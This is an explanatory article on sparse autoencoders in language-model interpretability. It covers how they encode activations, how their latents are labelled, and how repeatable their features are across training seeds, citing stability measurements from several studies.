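# Sparse autoencoders and the reliability of their features: repeatability across training seeds, behaviour on unfamiliar data, and steering

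## What a sparse autoencoder does and what was hoped of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of items from a long learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs in the hope that each dictionary item corresponds to one concept the language model uses, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method drew wide attention in 2023, and by mid-2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had applied it to large commercial models. Researchers now disagree about how far to trust its results, partly because different studies use the word "reliable" for quite different properties.

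### Activations, neurons and concepts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation and written h below. The list often contains thousands of numbers. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares such lists to longitude and latitude. Just as those two numbers locate a place on the earth's surface, a few thousand numbers locate a token in an imaginary space with that many dimensions.

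In some parts of a model, each number in an activation is the output of one neuron. Reading an activation one neuron at a time sometimes works, but it often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer can infer very little from seeing one fire.

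The usual alternative starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space rather than as a single number in the list. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the direction of one concept and each α measures how strongly that concept is present. The standard illustration comes from word vectors, where Paris minus France plus Italy is close to Rome. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts fit it awkwardly. Days of the week and months of the year, for example, seem to lie around a circle in a plane, though *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still disagree about what produces the circle.

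If concepts are directions, a model with n dimensions has room for only n concepts whose directions are all perpendicular to one another. If the directions need only be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit can grow exponentially with n. In superposition, the model uses this extra room to encode more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one concept slightly shifts the readings for others, which is called interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small artificial networks use superposition when concepts are rare. They trained a network to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every concept was always present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network stored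 four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a nonlinear step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes much of the remaining interference.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because five directions in a plane cannot each have their own axis. But a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows that neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common patterns, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln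 2 ≈ 0.69. Firing on two patterns gives the lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and add that dictionary methods can return interpretable items even where there is no superposition. Interpretable features from an SAE are therefore weak evidence for superposition, the theory that motivated SAEs.

### How the network encodes and rebuilds an activation

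An SAE searches for concept directions with no list of concepts to start from. It has two parts. The encoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

where W_enc contains one row of weights for each latent, that is, for each coordinate of the code. Multiplying the activation by a row and adding a bias gives that latent's pre-activation, a measure of how well h matches the row. The function σ then sets most of these values to zero, and the resulting list z is the sparse code. The decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

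ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the decoder vectors, and together they make up the dictionary. Each one enters the sum in proportion to the value of its latent. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on z)

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared reconstruction error and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a sparser code. Neither meaning nor the language model's later use of h enters the formula.

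A tiny case shows what the penalty is for. Shi and colleagues discuss three concepts stored in a plane, at angles of 120° to one another, an arrangement that also turns up in trained toy models. Take the decoder vectors

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

and let the encoder use the same three vectors as its rows, with no biases and with ReLU as σ. For the activation h = (3, 0) the pre-activations are 3, −1.5 and −1.5. ReLU removes the negative values, the code is (3, 0, 0), and 3d₁ rebuilds the activation exactly. But the code (4, 1, 1) would rebuild it exactly too, because the three vectors sum to zero. Reconstruction error cannot tell the two codes apart. Only the preference for sparsity selects (3, 0, 0).

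If two concepts occur together, so that h = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), the pre-activations are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The encoder has missed the second concept and understated the first. A slower search through combinations of decoder vectors would have found the correct code, (2, 1, 0). Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker encoder partly because a powerful search might recover concepts from the activations that the language model, which runs no such search, cannot access.

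The SAEs of 2023 combined ReLU with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values. Penalising the number of nonzero latents would be more natural, but that count stays the same when a value changes slightly, so it gives gradient-based training no signal. With an L1 penalty, the decoder vectors must have a fixed length (or the penalty must take their length into account), since an SAE could otherwise halve its latent values and double its vectors, lowering the penalty without changing its reconstruction. L1 also causes shrinkage, which makes latent values too small. In the example with h = (3, 0) and λ = 1, the total loss is lowest when the first latent equals 2.5 rather than 3, so the SAE finds the right concept but underestimates its strength.

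Later designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a batch of tokens, with an average of k per token, so a token with more structure can use more latents. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets pre-activations below it to zero. Suppose an SAE with three latents computes pre-activations of 3.0, 2.5 and 0.2 for one token and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 for another. With k = 1, TopK keeps 3.0 and 0.6, while BatchTopK, applied to the two tokens as a batch during training, keeps 3.0 and 2.5.

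| Rule | Values kept, first token | Values kept, second token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 2.5, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| BatchTopK, k = 1 on average | 3.0, 2.5 | none |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 0.5 | 3.0, 2.5 | 0.6 |

The L1 penalty has to push weak pre-activations below zero during training, because ReLU alone does not remove them. Barez and colleagues find that no variant is best in every setting, and they caution that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results on practical tasks.

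### How latents get their names

Training produces numbered latents without names. A dictionary may contain millions of them, so researchers mostly have a language model name them, which is called automatic interpretation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, followed a method that OpenAI researchers had designed for neurons. They collected passages on which a latent fires and had GPT-4 describe what the passages share. A language model then used only this description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In detection scoring, a simpler variant, the language model is given a mixed set of passages and only has to pick out those on which the latent fires.

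The results are less tidy than the best examples suggest. Cunningham and colleagues listed the first five latents of one dictionary, in arbitrary order. Among them, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms and court references scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that description predicted worse than chance. On average, their latents still scored well above neurons and several other kinds of direction in the early layers, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the final layer.

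Bricken and colleagues also had a person rate latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The ratings covered weak as well as strong activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning to anyone who inspects only their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The rater was one of the paper's authors, and the sample covered only 162 latents and neurons, but neither fact would easily explain such a large gap.

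Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a linear probe starts with a concept the researcher has chosen. The researcher collects activations labelled for the concept's presence or absence, then fits a weight vector w and a bias b so that w·h + b is high when the concept is present. This requires labels and finds only concepts that someone thought to look for. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties are linearly readable even in networks with random weights. A poor probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. If two rare concepts occupy opposite ends of a single axis, a ReLU can read both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout captures only half the variance of each.

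### The work of 2023 and 2024

In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images into sparse combinations of learned patterns and found that the patterns resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made this kind of decomposition a standard tool for language models.

Cunningham and colleagues studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Besides scoring labels, they tested whether latents could localise a behaviour, in this case identifying who receives the snack in an unfinished sentence such as "Alice gave a snack to". They replaced latent values with those from a sentence about a different recipient. This moved the model's output toward the new name with fewer and smaller edits than editing along principal components, a classical way of choosing directions.

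Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a single-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and closely examined one with 4,096 latents. One of its latents fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and no single neuron served the same function. When SAE reconstructions replaced the layer's real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides.

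Nobody yet knew whether this would work in a model people actually used. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) reported results from SAEs of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Some latents were abstract enough to fire on the same idea in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. OpenAI researchers meanwhile trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

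The result that reached the public was a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee recounts that for 24 hours Anthropic let people talk to a version of Claude with that latent's vector added to its internal representation of every word. The chatbot brought the bridge into its answers whatever the question, and most people had never before seen an interpretability result change a model's behaviour.

The larger ambition, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2022, was to "identify and enumerate over all features" in a model. With a complete list, researchers could argue that certain mechanisms, such as one for deliberate deception, are absent, and could look for dangers nobody had thought to test for. Finding individual latents is not enough for this, because an incomplete list cannot establish an absence. The 2024 results did not yet support such uses. The reconstructions in Claude 3 Sonnet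 accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which may leave up to 35% unexplained, and about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues were also cautious about the latents they found for lying and power-seeking, noting that representing the concept of lying is different from lying.

### Five meanings of "reliable"

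Calling the Arabic-script latent reliable could mean at least five things, each of which needs its own test.

- The latent is repeatable: it returns when training starts again from a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. This is a live worry, since, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, recall, SAEs trained on the same activations can learn substantially different dictionaries.
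- It is better than chance. Its label and its scores beat those from a suitable random control, such as an SAE with random directions or one trained on a language model with scrambled weights.
- It is general, so that it still detects Arabic in out-of-distribution data, for instance in chat messages if the training text came from newspapers.
- It is controlling: changing its value changes what the model writes, in the way the label predicts.
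- It is uniquely determined. No other dictionary fits the evidence equally well while dividing the same activations into different concepts.

Shi and colleagues grade claims on a six-level scale that overlaps with this list. It runs from showing only that a concept is present in the activations, through recovering its exact direction, to explaining the model well enough to predict what it will do under new interventions. The scale has no separate level for retraining or random controls, which test the procedure that produced the latent more than the latent itself.

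Success on one of these tests tells us little about the others. A latent can detect Arabic in any kind of text, yet changing its value can have no effect on the model's output. A training procedure with a strong enough bias could also produce the same dictionary from every seed, even if a different dictionary that it never finds fits the activations just as well.

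## How many features return when training is repeated

Repeatability is the simplest of the five properties to test. Researchers train an SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the seed, and measure the share of latents in the first run that have a counterpart in the second. Published figures range from under 2% to more than 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how studies define a counterpart, and much of the rest comes from the size, sparsity and training length of the SAEs.

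### Finding a latent's counterpart

Latent 500 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 500 in another. Suppose we reorder the three decoder vectors from the earlier example as d₃, d₁, d₂ and rearrange the encoder's rows to match. The code for h = (3, 0) changes from (3, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 0), but the reconstruction stays the same. Training does not favour either order, so comparing latents by index could show no matches between two dictionaries that contain the same vectors.

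Researchers compare directions instead. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. A stricter rule allows each latent only one partner, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The two rules can disagree. Suppose latents a₁ and a₂ from one run have these cosines with latents b₁ and b₂ from another:

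| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The nearest-neighbour rule matches both a₁ and a₂ to b₁, and with a threshold of 0.7 both count as having returned. The one-to-one rule pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, because 0.9 + 0.3 is more than 0.2 + 0.8. Only a₁ then counts as having returned, since 0.3 is below the threshold.

The choice between the two rules has made little difference on real dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got sets of matched latents that overlapped by 98%. It matters more whether two latents must agree in their decoder vectors, in their encoder rows, or in both.

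### What two runs share, and what nine runs share

The best-known result comes from Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, first released as a preprint in January 2025. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired the same two latents and both cosine similarities reached 0.7.

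The main test used two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the output of a feed-forward block in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. By this definition, they shared 42% of their latents. Most latents either matched closely or barely matched at all. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, the shared portion was 30%.

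An earlier post by EleutherAI, both authors' research group, gives 53% for the same model, layer, dictionary size and amount of text, apparently under the same rule. The post reports more overlap throughout. The share of latents with no counterpart in any other run falls to 35% after three runs, a level the published analysis reaches only after nine. Neither document explains the gap. Both report the same average cosines, 0.72 where the two matchings agree and 0.33 where they disagree, so the SAEs may well be the same and the counting different. The published 42% is safer to cite.

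Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs and found that about 35% of the latents in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many runs they added, though the extrapolation rests on nine runs.

Some of these one-off latents have clear meanings. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 86.5%. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and a vague description about characters embedded in longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair to show the contrast, and latents shared by more runs did score higher on average. But the example shows that a readable label does not guarantee a repeatable latent, and that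 any single run misses some readable latents that another would find.

Four training choices changed the overlap:

- Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents.
- So did TopK SAEs with a larger k.
- Longer training raised the overlap.
- On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared.

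Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a universal list of the model's features. They also observed that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, which counts against the hope that scale would fill the gaps. This matters because the dictionaries for commercial models are far larger than any in their study.

### One SAE trained 96 times

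A 42% overlap between two runs could mean that the same 42% of latents return every time and the others never do, or that every latent has a 42% chance of returning. In the first case, a researcher could find the dependable latents and work with those, but in the second, no latents would be dependable.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough SAEs to tell these situations apart. Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They trained each on a billion tokens, sampled in the same order every time. They took one run as the anchor and estimated, for each of its latents i, the probability of reappearing in another run:

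p̂ᵢ = (1/N) · Σₖ 1[ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ⁽⁰⁾, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7 ]

Here eᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the decoder vector of latent i in the anchor run, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the decoder vector of latent j in run k, and N = 95 is the number of other runs. The bracket equals 1 if run k contains any decoder vector close enough to eᵢ⁽⁰⁾, and 0 otherwise. The formula does not use encoder rows, and several anchor latents can match the same latent in another run. A latent is stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95, which means a match in 91 or more of the 95 runs. It is unstable if p̂ᵢ is at most 0.05, which means a match in four or fewer.

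The results look more like the first situation. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% were spread between the two, and the overall mean of 0.75 implies that their average reappearance rate was roughly 0.6. In a wider survey of models, the same paper reports 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, without explaining the difference, so these figures are not exact properties of GPT-2.

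Paulo and Belrose's 42% should be compared with Gerasimov and colleagues' mean of 0.75, which is the share of latents that find a match in an average second run. The 52% is a stricter measure because it counts only stable latents, which must find a match in nearly every run. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore found far more overlap, but they used a looser rule, a dictionary half the size and a different part of a different model.

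Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. At least in this setting, undertraining does not explain all of the instability.

Their survey also shows that larger SAEs don't always diverge more. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%. On layer 4 of GPT-2, the same change lowered it from 22% to 9%. In Gemma-2 2B, a newer model from Google, the unstable share stayed below 5% at every layer and size they tried, although the stable share dropped as the dictionary grew. Changing only the model and layer can thus reverse the effect of size, so results from Pythia are a weak guide to commercial models.

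### How much the unstable latents matter

The instability is less alarming if the latents that fail to return contribute almost nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by setting chosen latents to zero (masking them) and measuring the damage. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so masking equal numbers of each would be an unfair comparison. The researchers therefore masked four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. This more than makes up for the difference in frequency (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%), though stable latents also reach higher values when they fire.

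Masking the unstable latents barely changed explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Masking stable latents lowered it much more, even though only a quarter as many were masked. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into GPT-2, masking the stable latents also worsened next-token prediction far more.

The labels show the same pattern. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of a language model's descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of its descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. Unstable latents typically fire on words that begin with "wr" or "Tro", while stable ones typically fire on "so as to" and similar constructions, or on words for uncertainty. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

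This is good evidence that someone studying the main contents of a dictionary can mostly ignore the unstable latents. The evidence is weaker for someone using the dictionary for safety checks, because both tests average over ordinary text, and a real latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour would hardly affect the average. The decoder vectors from different runs also occupy much the same subspace, though they divide it differently, so the unstable latents are not random noise.

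### Stability against reconstruction

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with other kinds of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. The only design in the table not described earlier is HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
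| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The older ReLU design is by far the most repeatable, with almost no unstable latents, but its reconstructions are less accurate. With about 60 active latents, it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, roughly 1.5 times as much as TopK leaves with 64. Among the TopK SAEs, each increase in k improves reconstruction and reduces stability.

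The tradeoff between repeatability and reconstruction is not fixed, however. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80, and has a third as many unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also got both high stability and good reconstruction from dictionaries assembled from several runs. Researchers moved from ReLU to TopK largely to get better reconstruction at a given sparsity, and the table suggests that they lost some repeatability without measuring the loss.

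Paulo and Belrose offer a tentative reason for the difference. The training loss of any SAE has many local optima, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. TopK also introduces sudden jumps, because a tiny change in one pre-activation can push one latent out of the top k and bring another in.

### The argument that dictionaries are consistent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more hopeful in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which makes a case they first presented in a position paper in May 2025. They think the field has been too quick to accept inconsistency as unavoidable, when it could measure consistency routinely and choose training methods that improve it.

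Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with n decoder vectors each, aᵢ and bⱼ, it is

PW-MCC = (1/n) · max over one-to-one pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

This score is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing. It has no threshold and does not use the encoders. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M with 16,384 latents, and 0.79 on Gemma-2 2B with 65,536 latents.

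Song and colleagues support this with a theorem. If two TopK SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly, their encoders recover every possible code with k active latents, and the data are varied enough, then their dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their vectors. No real SAE reconstructs perfectly, and the researchers concede that nobody can tell from a finite sample whether the data are varied enough. For language models, they therefore treat a high score only as evidence of approximate consistency.

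Their experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, show more directly how dictionary size affects agreement between runs. With 80 true features and 160 latents, each run found nearly all of them (with an average cosine of 0.95 to the true features), but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. The spare latents had become near-copies of true features, and each run had made different copies. With 800 true features and 80 latents, agreement with the true features fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60, because each run had to leave out most of the features. Low agreement between runs can therefore mean that a dictionary is too small or too large, and if it is too large, the learned features may still be accurate.

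These results contradict Paulo and Belrose less than they first appear to. Song and colleagues tried six values of k and reported the one with the highest consistency, which on Pythia-160M was k = 20, the smallest. Since consistency tends to fall as k rises, this is close to a best case, and it fits their claim that high consistency is achievable rather than typical. An average of 0.82 can also include many poor matches. In their TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, 17% of the matched pairs had a cosine below 0.58, well short of the 0.7 rule. A language model gave very similar descriptions to the features in pairs above 0.58, with an average similarity rating of 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.7 in the lowest group, where cosines were around 0.1.

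Studies disagree about whether TopK or standard ReLU dictionaries are more consistent across runs. Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent design and ReLU the least, with a score of only 0.47 on Pythia-160M, while Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found the reverse. Dead latents explain part of the disagreement. Many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries hardly ever fired, and a latent that never fires learns nothing, so there is no reason for it to resemble any latent in another run. PW-MCC averages over all latents, including these. Among live latents, those that fired more often were also more consistent: in the TopK dictionary, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. A ReLU dictionary with few dead latents could therefore rank very differently from one with many, but no study has yet trained both designs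 in both laboratories' settings to test whether this explains the whole reversal.

### How the measure decides the answer

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, scored the same SAEs in several ways, which isolates the effect of the measure. They trained three SAEs with 1,568 latents on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the version with common training defaults, 48% of latents matched a latent in another run with a decoder cosine above 0.7. Under Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also requires the encoders to agree, the figure was 1.7%. The average cosine between a latent and its best match was 0.48. Depending on the measure, an author could describe these dictionaries as half shared or as almost entirely different.

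The encoder requirement is the most likely cause of the gap, because the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching made little difference in the language-model studies. Whether a study should impose this requirement depends on how the latents will be used. It matters for using a latent as a detector, which depends mainly on when the latent fires, but may not matter for steering a model by adding the latent's decoder vector.

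Chance almost never produces a cosine similarity above the 0.7 threshold. In 512 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, and even the closest of 16,000 random directions to a given one would usually stay below 0.2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this on pairs of real dictionaries by randomly rotating one of them, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7.

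But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a long way from identity. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula that shows how much difference this permits. Compare what two matched latents add to the same activations, and divide the squared difference by the squared size of the first latent's contribution. The result is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

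where c is the cosine of the decoder vectors, ρ measures how closely the two latents' values agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Let the two latents fire in perfect proportion, so that ρ = 1, and choose the most favourable r. The error is then 1 − c², which for c = 0.7 is 0.51. About half of the first latent's contribution, in squared terms, is missing or wrong. Li's tolerance was 0.25, and no pair can meet it unless c is at least 0.87.

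To apply that tolerance to the output of the whole network, Li removed a latent's contribution from a vision model, separately removed the contribution of its match from another run, and compared the two changes in the model's output. Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. The simple rule that best predicted which pairs would pass on a separate development set required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. The geometry carries over to language models, but the percentages may not, because these were ReLU dictionaries for images.

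Lim and colleagues' results are more reassuring about the looser rule. They matched latents by decoder vectors alone, but the matched latents in Pythia-70M also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with close to zero for the second-best match. So in well-trained dictionaries, a decoder match usually finds a latent that responds to the same inputs.

### Size, sparsity and training length

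Studies differ in the SAEs they train as well as in their measures. Lim and colleagues called a latent stable if it had a match in each of two other runs. In SAEs trained on Pythia-70M for a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable with 64 active latents (k = 64) and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. Dead latents made up 69% of the k = 256 dictionary, but even among live latents only 16% were stable. The model's activations have 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and sparsity is supposed to single out one code among the many that fit an activation.

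Jedryszek and Crook also trained ordinary TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the layer that Lim and colleagues used. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, and fewer than 2% met the stricter rule. Their dictionaries were twice as large, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Training length may account for more, because in Lim and colleagues' SAEs with k = 64, only 15% of the latents they could classify were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion.

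The effects of dictionary size and training length are also hard to separate because, with k fixed, doubling the dictionary halves the number of examples an average latent learns from. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore be due to too little training. Reconstruction error does not reveal this. In experiments with limited computing power, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. A team that stops training when the error levels off may therefore stop well before its latents have stabilised.

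Most of these figures are probably too favourable in one respect. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every run on the same data in the same order, so their counts measure sensitivity only to the starting weights. Lim and colleagues expect the shared order to make runs easier to match. Independent teams would rarely use the same order, or even the same dataset.

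Few teams can afford to train an SAE many times to learn which latents to trust. Lim and colleagues used six simple statistics from a single run to predict which latents would return in others. Their predictions ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. How often a latent fires, used alone, gave 61%. The best single predictor, at 82%, was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to return. This surprised the researchers, who had expected isolated vectors to be more dependable because a crowded region seems to leave each run free to place its vectors differently.

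## Why many dictionaries fit the same activations

Suppose one training run produces three decoder vectors of length 1 in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and a second run produces three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Any point in the plane lies between two neighbouring vectors of either set, so both dictionaries can rebuild it exactly with at most two active latents and no negative values. The point (1.5, 0.87), for instance, is twice the 0° vector plus the 120° vector, and also twice the 60° vector plus the 300° vector. Yet every vector is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so no features count as shared under the usual 0.7 rule.

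Song and colleagues' measure gives the opposite result. It ignores sign, and each vector in one set has an exact opposite in the other, so the two dictionaries get a perfect score of 1. Both results are defensible. The dictionaries cover the same plane, but because latents cannot go negative, a latent and its opposite are active at different points. At the point (3, 0), for example, the 0° latent equals 3 and the 180° latent equals 0.

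The data may favour one dictionary. If each activation contains a single concept and lies along 0°, 120° or 240°, then with k = 1 only the first dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly. With k = 2 both do, so reconstruction error no longer distinguishes them. An L1 penalty still would, because the penalty for (3, 0) is 3 with the first dictionary and 6 with the second. But if the activations are spread evenly in all directions, the average L1 penalty is the same for both. The difference between k = 1 and k = 2 fits the finding that TopK SAEs become less repeatable as k grows. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly interpret that trend as a sign that tighter sparsity leaves fewer equivalent solutions.

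### Subspaces that return when their vectors do not

In real dictionaries, the unstable latents seem to come from particular regions of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the stable and unstable decoder vectors, roughly the number of dimensions each set substantially uses. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. In samples of equal size, the stable vectors used about 620 of them and the unstable vectors used between 450 and 500.

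They then tested whether the main directions of the unstable vectors in one run also accounted for the unstable vectors in another. These directions did almost as well as the other run's own main directions, but a random 450-dimensional subspace would already capture about 59% of the variance. A second test gives stronger evidence: a linear classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder vectors in one run worked about equally well on other runs. Its accuracy was only moderate, but random training failures would not keep occurring in the same parts of the space.

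To test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause the instability, the researchers built artificial activations in 32 dimensions, each the sum of eight features. Eighty of the true features could point anywhere in the space, and another 20 all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true features poorly, although the subspace they spanned was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

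Free choice of directions within the plane cannot fully explain a rate that low. If four vectors are evenly spaced in a plane, every direction in that plane is within 45° of one of them, which is close enough for the 0.7 rule. The learned vectors must therefore have had large gaps between them or pointed partly out of the plane by mixing in other features.

The activations still contained the individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the other latents' contributions, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the 20 true features than the SAE's own vectors had been. The method required knowing how many features to look for, and putting the improved vectors back into the SAE did not improve its reconstructions. This second result suggests that training doesn't find these vectors because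 they would do little to reduce the loss. The researchers caution that their model demonstrates one possible cause of instability, and that other causes may operate in real language models.

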